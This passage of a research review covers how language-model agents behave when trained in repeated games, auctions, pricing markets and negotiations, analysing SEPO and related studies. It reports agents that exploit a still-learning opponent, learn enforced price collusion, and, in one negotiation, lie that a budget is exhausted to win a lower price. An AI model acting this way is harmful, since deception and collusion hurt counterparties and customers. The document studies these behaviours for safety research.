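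Both players in the experiments are copies of Gemma 2 2B. They play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updates its weights after every episode to raise its payoff in that episode. The shaper updates only after all five, to raise its payoff across the whole series, so it can give up points early if this changes how the learner plays later. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of how often each combination of moves has occurred.

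Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point a round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the remaining learner earned 0.10. The shaper first sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it until the shaper was defecting almost all the time.

The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. It lost that protection because it kept updating its weights on games that the shaper had influenced. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which random play guarantees an average of zero, the learner similarly lost 0.99 points a round out of a possible 1. An exploitability test on a frozen model can't detect this weakness, which lies in the training that continues afterwards. Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage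 Alignment agents before testing them against new learners, so their results don't show how the agents would fare against a shaper if they kept learning.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. With these payoffs, the same technique led both players to cooperate. The shaper earned 5.88 points a round and the learner 2.86, nearly the 3 points the learner gets for mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is the safe choice. The technique led to cooperation in this game without any change in payoffs. A shaper and a learner earned about 3.96 points each, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points each.

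In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's payoffs determined whether its opponent benefited or suffered. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with both players' total payoff, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects, the same weakness as in the utilitarian reward.

The selfish model trained by Tennant and colleagues learned to defect even against tit-for-tat, which would have rewarded it for cooperating over several rounds. The training software may explain this. Tennant and colleagues used the same open-source library as Garcia Segura and colleagues, who had to write their own version of the algorithm because the library's default treats each reply as a separate game. If Tennant and colleagues used that default, their model received credit only for the immediate payoff, which is always higher for defection.

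*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teaching small neural-network agents to reciprocate without seeing their partner's payoffs. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move, then estimates the partner's payoff by imagining itself in the partner's position. Adding this estimate to its own expected payoff gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a punishing one. The agent switches between the two depending on how the partner behaves.

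According to Morri and colleagues, a single frozen agent of this kind can lead ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. For language models, the main attraction of this approach is that it would remove Advantage Alignment's need to know the partner's payoffs. But the estimate only makes sense if both players have the same moves and rank the outcomes in the same way, which a buyer and a seller, for example, would not.

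### Changing the game instead of the model

Besides training, changing a game's rules can get self-interested models to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and left the models as they were. They tested versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen from 2024 and 2025, and told every model to maximise its own points.

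When the models played only once, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. This was true of models with and without extended reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues then compared four changes to the rules:

- The same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Partners change every round, but each player can see its new partner's record.
- Players can let a mediator choose their move, under a plan that all of them know in advance.
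- Players can sign contracts that pay or charge them for particular moves.

The table gives the average results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens in a simulation where models that earn more become more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
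| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 0.23 to 0.32 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the repeated game, selecting models by their payoffs raised cooperation nearly to its maximum, whereas Piche and colleagues found that training on payoffs alone destroyed it. The results probably differ because selection starts with finished models, several of which already reciprocate, so models that defect receive lower payoffs and become rarer. Payoff-only training has to produce reciprocity by changing one model in small steps, and the first steps towards defection raise the model's payoff before its partner has learned to punish them.

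Reciprocity also depended heavily on having the same partner. When partners changed, the models could see whether a new partner had cooperated with others, yet they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Advantage Alignment, SEPO and the moral rewards all train agents in games with one continuing partner, so their results provide little evidence about whether the agents would treat a stranger fairly.

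## The collusion penalty in auctions and pricing

Two players in the prisoner's dilemma do well by cooperating and retaliating against betrayal, and they harm nobody else. Sellers follow much the same strategy when they keep prices high and retaliate against undercutting, but their customers pay more. SEPO's collusion term, c, should discourage the sellers' behavior without discouraging ordinary cooperation, so the definition of collusion matters.

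### Three definitions of collusion

Under the broadest definition, collusion is any outcome in which prices are higher, or bids lower, than competition would produce. A narrower definition also requires the firms to gain jointly at someone else's expense. The narrowest, which Tran and Yu (2026) use in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also requires enforcement, because a cartel member could otherwise earn more by undercutting the rest.

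The definitions can give different results for the same behaviour. A firm that sets its price far too high by mistake harms its customers, but it loses so many sales that it gains nothing. Two firms that both charge a high price out of habit gain at their customers' expense, but if one of them could cut its price without the other reacting, nobody is enforcing the arrangement.

Arumugam and colleagues define c as the rate at which the agent "engages in harmful coordination" with a collusive partner, and they estimate it from the two players' joint behaviour. They don't give a formula, but a rate of joint behaviour measures outcomes and doesn't require the bidders to gain anything. In the auction, the partner is a script called CollusiveLow. If it bids low in every round, it can't reveal enforcement, just as the always-cooperating partner in the prisoner's dilemma can't.

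### What low bidding is worth in SEPO's auction

The auction is simple enough that we can calculate when collusion would be profitable and what could sustain it. The calculations below are not in the paper by Arumugam and colleagues. Like the earlier single-round calculation, they assume that the two bidders' values are independent.

Suppose the rival bids 1 when it values the item at 2, and bids 2 when it values the item at 4. A bidder can then expect these payoffs:

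| Own value | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |

The best bids are 1 with the low value and 2 with the high value. These match the rival's bids, which confirms the equilibrium described earlier. Each bidder earns 0.875 on average and the seller receives 1.75.

If both always bid 1, each bidder earns 1 and the seller receives 1. The two bidders cannot earn more in total with any other pattern of bids, but each gains only 0.125 a round, while the seller loses 0.75.

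The bidders' profits are therefore a poor way to detect collusion here. SEPO's evaluation played 120 rounds against each opponent. Over that many rounds, chance would typically shift a competitive bidder's average payoff by about 0.07, more than half of what collusion adds. Chance would shift the seller's average revenue by only about 0.04, so a fall of 0.75 would be easy to detect. Arumugam and colleagues do not report the seller's revenue.

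Low bidding needs enforcement because a bidder with the high value gains 0.5 by raising its bid from 1 to 2. Suppose the rival responds by returning to competitive bidding for good. This costs the deviator 0.125 in every later round. If δ is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, the threat works when

0.5 ≤ 0.125 · δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.8.

That calculation assumes the auction never ends, but SEPO's six rounds would also be enough to sustain collusion. The single round has a second equilibrium that is harsher for the bidders, in which they bid 2 with the low value and 3 with the high value. Each earns 0.375, and the seller receives 2.75. If the bidders can see each other's bids and count all rounds equally, they can agree to bid 1 in the first five rounds, bid competitively in the last, and switch to the harsher equilibrium after any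 deviation. A bidder who raises its bid in round five gains 0.5 but loses 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5 in round six, so it only breaks even, and a bidder who deviates earlier ends up worse off. The eight-round prisoner's dilemma has no such punishment, since mutual defection is its only single-round equilibrium.

SEPO's auction therefore allows real, enforced collusion, but a partner that always bids 1 would not reveal it. A purely competitive agent facing this partner would bid 1 when its value is low and 2 when its value is high. If c counts the rounds in which both bid low, this agent has a c of 0.5 without colluding. The payoffs from these games don't count towards u, so a working penalty would teach the agent never to bid 1 against this partner, even when it values the item at 2 and any higher bid earns nothing or loses money.

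### The reported auction results

In the auction, SEPO gives e a weight of 1.2, c a weight of 1 and external cost a weight of 1.8. Arumugam and colleagues report these results, where relative advantage is the GTBench metric that compares the agent's payoff with its opponents':

| Model and stage | Payoff per round | e | External cost | Safety score | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
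| Gemma 4, original | 0.514 | 0.146 | 0.380 | −2.049 | +0.478 |
| Gemma 4, warm-start | 0.646 | 0.000 | 0.208 | −1.054 | +0.149 |
| Gemma 4, SEPO step 75 | 0.750 | 0.021 | 0.208 | −0.900 | +0.130 |
| Qwen 3.5, original | 0.514 | 0.042 | 0.490 | −2.861 | +0.373 |
| Qwen 3.5, warm-start | 0.542 | 0.250 | 0.344 | −1.783 | +0.230 |
| Qwen 3.5, SEPO final | 0.563 | 0.125 | 0.255 | −1.200 | +0.122 |

The lack of a column for c matters most in this game, where collusion is a real possibility. Both models' payoffs, external costs and safety scores improved. For Gemma, the warm-start produced most of the improvement in the safety score and all of the fall in external cost.

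The values of e are not very informative, because AggressiveBid, the only script in the exploit pool, gains nothing on average. Over 120 rounds, chance would typically shift its average gain by up to about 0.09. Only the 0.250 for Qwen's warm-start is clearly larger.

The last column shows that both models' advantage over their opponents shrank after training. Both models earned more, so their opponents must have gained even more. If we treat the reported averages as ratios of average payoffs, the opponents' payoff rose from about 0.18 to 0.58 a round against Gemma and from about 0.23 to 0.44 against Qwen. These figures are rough because the metric may also cover opponents outside the training pool. Two bidders can both earn more if the item goes more often to whoever values it most, and the lower external cost suggests that some of this happened. They can also both earn more by paying the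 seller less. An agent trained to avoid collusion could therefore have learned to compete less aggressively, and the published figures would not show it.

Arumugam and colleagues explain the negative safety scores by saying that "no Nash equilibrium exists against the AggressiveBid exploiter". But a Nash equilibrium is defined for a game in which all players can choose their strategies, and this game has at least the two described above. AggressiveBid is a fixed script, so the agent only needs a best response to it, which does exist. With a value of 4, the agent should bid 3, tie and earn 0.5 on average. With a value of 2, it should bid 1 or 2 and let the script win. Across both values, this strategy earns an average of 0.25 a round.

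The paper also says that the best response requires overbidding and so conflicts with payoff maximisation. But a bid of 3 for an item worth 4 is not an overbid, and a best response maximises payoff by definition. No equilibrium includes AggressiveBid's strategy, because a bidder who values the item at 2 should never bid 3, but this flaw in the script wouldn't stop an agent from learning to play well against it.

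The script also cannot explain the scores. Gemma's warm-started model has a safety score of −1.054 even though its e is zero. For the original Qwen model, e takes only 0.05 points off a score of −2.861.

### Forcing a firm to cheat

Tran and Yu test for enforcement directly. Their main experiments use a pricing game in which two firms with a cost of 1 per unit sell similar products over many periods. Customers shift gradually to whichever firm is cheaper. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.92. On the price index, 0 is the equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

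The test copies a running market, including each agent's history and the random seeds for its later replies. In the copy, one firm must cut its price by 10% for one period. Both markets then continue, and the difference between the rival's prices in the two markets shows how it responds to the cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 in the next period has a response of 1.

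Even without collusion, a firm that cares only about its current profit responds to a competitor's price cut by lowering its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore test for punishment by looking for a larger response than this, and for a cut that loses money over the following periods for the firm that made it. To check the test, they told Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price and punish cuts. These agents lowered their prices by 1.72 per unit, and the firm that cut its price lost money, so the test detects punishment when it is present.

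The agents in the training experiments were mostly copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, trained with GRPO. As in the training by Piche and colleagues, each move received credit for the profits that followed it. Tran and Yu trained the model against three rivals, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table gives results from the first run of each kind, with profits relative to those in the Nash equilibrium.

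| Trained against | Price index | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 13.12 | 0.13 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | No |
| A tit-for-tat rival | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A cheating rival | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | No |

The untrained model charged so much that it earned only 13% of the equilibrium profit. This is extreme collusion by the outcome definition, but neither firm gained from it or reacted to the other.

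In self-play, the model learned a fixed rule of adding 0.50 to its cost, which it followed in all but 2 of 8,000 prices. The result looks competitive because the equilibrium markup is 0.47. But when Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, the model still added about 0.50, although the equilibrium markup was now 4.73. At the original scale, a price cut loses money only because the price is already near the equilibrium.

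The tit-for-tat rival started at the monopoly price and then copied the agent's previous price. Undercutting this rival won customers for only one period before it matched the cut, so the agent learned to keep its price high. When paired with a copy of itself, the trained agent charged exactly 2 every time. Either copy could have raised its profit by cutting its price, because the other would not have reacted. The agent had learned that price cuts are punished, but it had not learned to punish them itself because tit-for-tat never cuts its price first. All three runs ended this way, but when a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, was paired with itself, its prices drifted below the equilibrium.

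The cheating rival charged the monopoly price in about half of the periods and 10 to 25% less in the rest. The agent learned to copy the rival's price from the previous period, which was profitable against the cheater. Although the agent was never rewarded for enforcing a high price, this rule does so when two copies of the agent play each other, because a firm that undercuts has its cut matched in the next period and loses more than it gained.

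### How robust the enforcement was

Tran and Yu trained nine agents against the cheating rival. When each agent was paired with a copy of itself, seven kept prices well above the equilibrium and the other two fell into price wars. For four of the seven, a 10% price cut lost money. The exact 95% confidence interval for four out of nine is 14% to 79%, so the true share is very uncertain. Two of the four results were also narrow, and one reversed when Tran and Yu repeated the test. Three of nine runs with other models produced enforcement.

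Even the successful pairs punished only large price cuts. They charged 2, slightly above the monopoly price, so a small cut brought them closer to the price most profitable for both. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. A firm that could choose the size of its cut would choose a small one, so these pairs are not in equilibrium. Whether they pass the test depends partly on the size of the cut.

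The agent could have deterred its rival from cheating during training, but it did not learn to do so in any of the nine runs. If it answered a cheating price with one at least 0.1 below both that price and the Nash price, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. This price war cost 27% of a period's equilibrium profit, but an agent that always responded this way would have earned about 5% more over an episode than one that matched the rival's price cuts.

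GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries, and in each run the model tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. Matching a price cut is easier to find because the prompt includes the rival's last price. Simple learning programs that try every price discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about thirty times as much experience.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to cheating with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the price war itself. The agent learned to respond with a price war in all four runs. In three of them, however, the trained copies did so only in situations like those where the price war had been forced, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. These copies settled at a price of 2 instead. At that price they matched a 10% cut only once, and the cut was profitable.

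These results come from small models in two-player markets, tested with price cuts that lasted a single period. The test would miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating, and larger models or longer training might produce strategies that these agents did not learn. The results are more useful as evidence that different strategies can produce the same prices than as estimates of how often collusion occurs.

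### What a penalty on prices or profits would miss

The pairs trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheating rival charged almost the same prices and earned almost the same profits. A penalty based on prices or profits would therefore treat them alike, although only one pair enforced its prices. Observing their normal play for longer would not distinguish them, because both firms in each pair charge 2 in nearly every period and there are no price cuts to show how a firm responds.

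An outcome measure can also change when the agent's behaviour does not. Tran and Yu's other market is a model of financial trading, in which two traders know an asset's value and other traders place random orders. Large orders move the price against the informed traders, so both do better if both hold back. If each orders b units per unit of value, the measure of collusion is

index = 4 · (1 − √2 · b / s),

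where s is the volume of random trading relative to how much the asset's value varies. An index of 0 is competition and 1 is a full cartel. In self-play, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the value it saw in the prompt, so b was 1. With s at 2, the formula gives an index of 1.17, close to the measured 1.18, and the traders earned about as much as a cartel. With s at 1, the same rule gives −1.66, far more competitive than the equilibrium. The model also placed the same orders when it had no rival at all.

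Customers who pay 2 instead of 1.47 are still worse off, whether or not the sellers would punish a price cut. An outcome penalty is a reasonable way to discourage that harm, but SEPO already has a term for harm to others, the external cost x, so c must measure something about the agents' conduct to add anything.

A penalty on enforcement alone would have the opposite problem, because it would also penalise reciprocity that harms no outsider. The tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma and the agents that Piche and colleagues trained to reciprocate both make deviation unprofitable. A useful c would have to penalise an agent for making a deviation unprofitable only when the arrangement it protects harms an outsider. In the auction, this would mean copying a game in which both players bid 1, forcing one to bid 2, and checking whether the other player's later bids reduce the deviator's payoff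 by more than the 0.5 points it gained. The outsider's loss is the fall in the seller's revenue.

Such a penalty would avoid the cancellation in SEPO's printed formulas if training compared several continuations from the same forced deviation, because the penalties would then differ according to whether the agent retaliated. Judging by Tran and Yu's test, this would roughly double the number of model calls. Nobody has reported training a model this way. One likely weakness, given the experiment with forced price wars, is that an agent might learn not to retaliate in the forced situations but still retaliate elsewhere.

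### Untrained models in pricing and auctions

Most of the evidence for collusion between language models comes from models that received instructions but no training in the game. Besides the auctions described earlier, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices, which stayed above the competitive level. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) reported coordination in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit prices.

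Newer models have given mixed results with similar prompts. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano in a pricing game with four permitted prices. GPT-5-nano almost always went straight to the competitive price. GPT-5-mini did the same when it had no earlier games in its prompt, unless the game started at high prices. Luo and colleagues could not repeat Fish and colleagues' original experiment because the older models were no longer available, so the difference may come from the models, the prompts or the smaller choice of prices.

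Earlier experience made GPT-5-mini much less competitive. Luo and colleagues gave it a record of games against another player and, in some versions, advice on how to adapt. They then matched six versions against each other for 50 rounds. They scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 is the monopoly level.

| Earlier games in the prompt | Advice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
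| Against tit-for-tat | Predict the other player's strategy and respond to it | 36.8 |
| Against a learning program that colludes robustly | None | 25.6 |
| None | None | 10.8 |

The first two versions earned close to monopoly profits against themselves and each other, and each was a best response to itself among the six. The version with tit-for-tat in its history could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering them. Tran and Yu's small model also learned to keep prices high by playing against a tit-for-tat rival. Playing against tit-for-tat can teach firms to overcharge for the same reason it teaches cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since the two games are very similar from the players' point of view.

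Tran and Yu found enforcement in only one of the nine untrained models they tested in pricing. Under their own prompt, six open models had price indices between 0.26 and 2.02, but changing the currency unit by a factor of ten moved the index in six of seven tests. An equilibrium does not depend on the currency unit, so these models were probably anchoring on the numbers in the prompt.

The exception was GPT-5.2, which they tested at high reasoning effort with the prompts of Fish and colleagues. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a firm that maximises its current profit. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit, at 1.14 times the equilibrium profit, was not significantly above equilibrium. A willingness to punish price cuts is therefore not enough to produce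 a cartel, because the firms also have to reach high prices in the first place.

Letting agents talk to each other produces much more alarming transcripts. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all played by language models from around mid-2025. Each auction ran for eight rounds, and the agents were told to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. Another model, o3, read the logs and rated the illegality of each agent's conduct out of ten. The share of games with a rating of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Some sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns to win.

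These ratings are weak evidence of collusion. The post does not compare prices with those in the same auction without chat, and o3 was itself one of the thirteen models tested, with 51% of its games rated 7 or more. Some high ratings went to a buyer and a seller who agreed on a price, which is not a cartel of sellers, though it may get around the auction's rules at the expense of other traders.

Proposals also don't show what agents will do. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange one message per period, 79 to 84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. In the pricing game, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and was the only model that retaliated.

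### Whether high prices show collusion

Luo and colleagues measure collusion by profits. Their index is

(average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit),

so by their measure the pair that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat would be fully collusive. They also ask whether firms would rationally choose such strategies. For simple learning programs with equal costs, they found stable combinations with indices of about 50% and 70%. When one firm had a cost of 0.8 and the other a cost of 1, collusion no longer persisted, because the cheaper firm had more to gain by competing.

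They found no credible threats among their pretrained pairs of policies, and suggest that realistic collusion may not need them. A threat is credible if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. Tran and Yu use a less strict standard, counting any response that makes a deviation unprofitable, even from an agent that copies prices without any plan. The two studies therefore disagree more about definitions than about how agents behave.

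Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues relied partly on a correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. But two firms that each maximise current profit also follow each other's prices. Tran and Yu reproduced the correlation with gpt-oss-20b agents told to consider only the current period, which gave them no reason to punish anyone. The correlation alone therefore can't support Fish and colleagues' conclusion. This doesn't refute the conclusion, because they had other evidence, including what the agents wrote and how they behaved after receiving altered plans.

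Simple learning programs show that both explanations can be right. In the pricing game, Tran and Yu's programs cut their prices by 1.3 times a rival's cut, and cheating lost money. In the trading market, similar programs moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel. A deviation there would have earned 23% of a period's equilibrium profit, and the programs never reacted to one, so banning retaliation would have changed nothing. Random trading early on had made some aggressive orders look bad, so the programs had stopped trying them. Correcting how they learned from untried orders removed the effect.

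## The external-cost penalty and negotiation

SEPO's remaining penalty, x, is supposed to act like a Pigouvian tax by charging the agent for the harm it causes to others.

Suppose a company can send up to four lorries through a village each night. The first earns it 10, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1, and each lorry costs the residents 4 in lost sleep.

| Charge per lorry | Lorries sent | Company's earnings before the charge | Residents' loss | Earnings minus loss |
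|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A charge of 4, the harm done by one more lorry, gives the best result. To set such a charge, SEPO would need to measure other people's losses, x, in payoff points and give them a weight of 1. It uses a weight of 1.8 in every game except Kuhn Poker, where the weight is zero.

### What x measures

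Arumugam and colleagues describe x as harm "outside the bilateral interaction", but what they measure falls mostly on the two players.

| Game | What x measures | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | How far the joint payoff falls short of the maximum | Both players |
| Auction | Value lost when the item goes to the bidder who values it less | Mainly the other bidder |
| Both negotiation games | How often talks break down | Both players |

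They also list the depletion of shared resources, but none of SEPO's five games has a shared resource. In the auction, x does not include the money that the seller loses to the bidders when they bid low.

The joint shortfall is a poor basis for a penalty even between two players. In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, the maximum total is 6 points. An agent that betrays a cooperator gains 2 points and its partner loses 3, so the total falls by only 1. If x is in payoff points, the penalty is 1.8, which is less than the agent's gain, so betrayal still benefits it. The agent receives the same penalty when its partner betrays it. When both defect, the shortfall is 4 points, but 2 of those are the agent's own loss, which its payoff already includes.

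In negotiation, x is a rate between 0 and 1, so the agent's penalty for a failed round is the same whether the players gave up a small gain or a large one. The penalty can even encourage deals that harm outsiders. If the company and a shop negotiate over the third and fourth lorries, a deal gives them a combined gain of 4 but leaves the residents 8 worse off. Since x is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, the penalty still favours the deal.

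A true third-party measure would need an outsider whose payoff depends on what the players do, and a baseline for comparison, such as what the residents would have lost without the deal. The difference would have to be in the same points as the agent's payoff. The software would have to calculate it separately for each rollout, because GRPO would cancel a value that was the same for every rollout in a group.

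Deals raise another difficulty because either player could have prevented the harm by refusing. If a deal gives each player 6 but the residents lose 8, a penalty of 8 on each player will make both reject it, even though their combined gain of 12 exceeds the residents' loss. A penalty of 4 on each player avoids this.

### The negotiation results

The main results pair Qwen with the ten-unit game and Gemma with the GTBench game, where players divide books, hats and balls. An appendix gives the other two pairings.

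| Game and model | Stage | Payoff per round | e | External cost | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units, Qwen 3.5 | Original | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.70 | −4.98 |
| | Warm-start | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.57 | −3.20 |
| | SEPO final | 2.17 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.74 |
| GTBench, Gemma 4 | Original | 6.04 | 0.06 | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| | Warm-start | 7.05 | 6.03 | 0.56 | −2.77 |
| | SEPO step 75 | 10.93 | 0.14 | 0.60 | +2.19 |
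| Ten units, Gemma 4 | Original | not reported | 0.00 | not reported | −1.32 |
| | Warm-start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.34 | −3.34 |
| | SEPO step 25 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.39 | −2.01 |
| GTBench, Qwen 3.5 | Original | 6.71 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −1.28 |
| | Warm-start | 5.41 | 1.72 | 0.56 | −2.23 |
| | SEPO final | 5.94 | 2.86 | 0.58 | −2.56 |

Both models improved in the main pairings and got worse in the other two. Gemma's payoff in the GTBench game rose by 81%. Arumugam and colleagues call its relative advantage of +0.17 the only positive one in negotiation, but they report +0.12 for the untrained Qwen in the same game in their appendix. Qwen's relative advantage fell to −0.10 after SEPO.

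The safety scores are again hard to reconstruct. SEPO rescales payoffs before applying the weights, but no single scale for payoffs and e produces both Gemma's warm-start score and its SEPO score in the GTBench game, unless the collusion term is negative.

Qwen's e of zero in the ten-unit game means that it never reached a deal with Selfish or Hardball in 160 rounds of evaluation. Those scripts demand 7 and 8 units, so any deal would have left them at least 4 points ahead and made e nonzero. Qwen earned nothing against them, though accepting their demands would have earned it 3 and 2 points a round.

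The GTBench game is similar. One of its two adversaries, GreedyNeg, demands every item, so the agent can only reach a deal by asking for nothing. If each quantity from one to four is equally likely, all the items together are worth an average of 25 points to a player. Gemma's e of 0.14 is equivalent to about one complete surrender in 160 rounds, while its warm-start value of 6.03 is equivalent to almost 40 in the same number of rounds. Gemma had learned to give in during the warm-start, and reinforcement learning largely reversed this.

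These refusals probably explain much of the external cost x. If x covered only the games that supply the payoff, Gemma would have reached a deal in 40% of rounds and earned 27 points per deal, more than the average total value of the items. The figures make more sense if x also covers games against the exploit pool. If the three training opponents and two adversaries have equal weight, failed talks with the adversaries account for 0.40 of Gemma's external cost of 0.60. For Qwen in the ten-unit game, they account for 0.33 of 0.60.

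The external cost rose by 0.02 to 0.05 in all four pairings from the warm-start to SEPO. Each rise is small enough to be due to chance, but e fell in three of the four pairings, as expected if the models made fewer concessions and so reached fewer deals.

Gemma's higher payoff also seems to have come partly from its opponents. Treating relative advantage as a ratio of average payoffs, as for the auction, gives these rough figures:

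| Gemma 4, GTBench | Gemma's payoff | Opponents' payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| Warm-start | 7.1 | 11.3 | 18.3 |
| SEPO step 75 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 18.7 |

On this estimate, the warm-start produced nearly all of the increase in the total. Reinforcement learning then moved about 3.5 points a round from the opponents to Gemma. Some of those points may have come from the greedy adversaries, if the metric includes them.

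### When deadlock scores better than a deal

In negotiation, SEPO weights e by 3 and x by 1.8. If an opponent demands 7 of the 10 units, conceding raises e by 4 points and refusing raises x by 1.

Which lowers the objective more depends on how SEPO rescales payoffs, which the paper leaves ambiguous. The paper's text sets the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3, which in this game would turn 5 points into 3. Its formula divides by the maximum payoff, which would turn 9 points into 3. The table gives the objective under both readings for one round against a single opponent, without the collusion term.

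| Result (opponent, agent) | Opponent's lead | 5 points become 3 | 9 points become 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 6 and 4 | 2 | −1.2 | −0.67 |
| Deal at 7 and 3 | 4 | −5.4 | −3.0 |
| Deal at 8 and 2 | 6 | −9.6 | −5.33 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

If the opponent demands d and the agent takes the rest, deadlock scores better when

s · (7d − 40) > 1.8,

where s is the scale, either 0.6 or one third. Under both readings, this is true for any whole-number demand of 7 or more. The agent does best by accepting 4 units and refusing 3, which fits Qwen's refusal to deal with either adversary. For a deal at 7 and 3 to score better than deadlock, the weight on e would have to be below 1.5 under the first reading or below 2.1 under the second.

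The preference for deadlock is probably stronger in SEPO, because Selfish belongs only to the exploit pool and the agent's 3 points from a deal with it don't count towards u. Without the agent's payoff, even a deal at 6 and 4 scores worse than deadlock. The paper's other definition of e, which compares the adversary's payoff with a fair payoff of 5, is more lenient. If that definition is used and the agent's payoff is included, a deal at 7 and 3 ties with deadlock under the first reading and beats it under the second. But Gemma's warm-start e of 3.00 can't be a per-round average under that definition, because the two adversaries could exceed the fair payoff by only 2.5 points on average.

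Correcting the penalty for a breakdown wouldn't solve the problem. When the agent refuses a demand of 7, the opponent loses 7 points, which become 4.2 or 2.33 after rescaling. Even if the penalty equaled this rescaled loss instead of 1.8, deadlock would still score better than the deal.

Refusing unequal offers makes sense if the opponent may respond by asking for less, since a player that always accepts what is left encourages opponents to demand more. But Selfish and Hardball never lower their demands, so refusing them only costs both sides money. Training against opponents that sometimes lower their demands would let an agent learn when holding out is worthwhile.

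### What trained negotiators do to the other side

Several groups have trained negotiators without SEPO's penalties. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a seller played by the untrained version of the same model. The buyer's reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The buyer got 0 if talks failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

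At first the buyer learned to open with very low offers. The seller kept refusing, and talks deadlocked until the buyer learned to concede enough to close deals. By the end it was opening low again and still closing about 90% of deals. Losing the payoff when talks failed was enough to teach the buyer to reach agreements, without a separate penalty.

The sellers did much worse. The deal rate rose from 73% to 92%, but the buyer's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. With failed talks counted as zero, the sellers' average share of the available gain fell from about 56% to 15%. SEPO's x would have reflected only the higher deal rate.

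In one published negotiation, the buyer had a budget of $56 and got the product for $30 after claiming that it could go no higher. Liu and colleagues describe this as persuasion, but the claim was false. The software blocked any offer below the sellers' cost, so they never sold at a loss.

In a study without that protection, some counterparties did lose money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller or as both, rewarding each trained agent only for its own profit. They used GRPO and a related algorithm, CISPO. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Training the seller, who knew the buyer's limit, raised the average price by 35% of the available gain with GRPO and by 47% with CISPO. With CISPO, the average price was higher than what the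 product was worth to the buyer.

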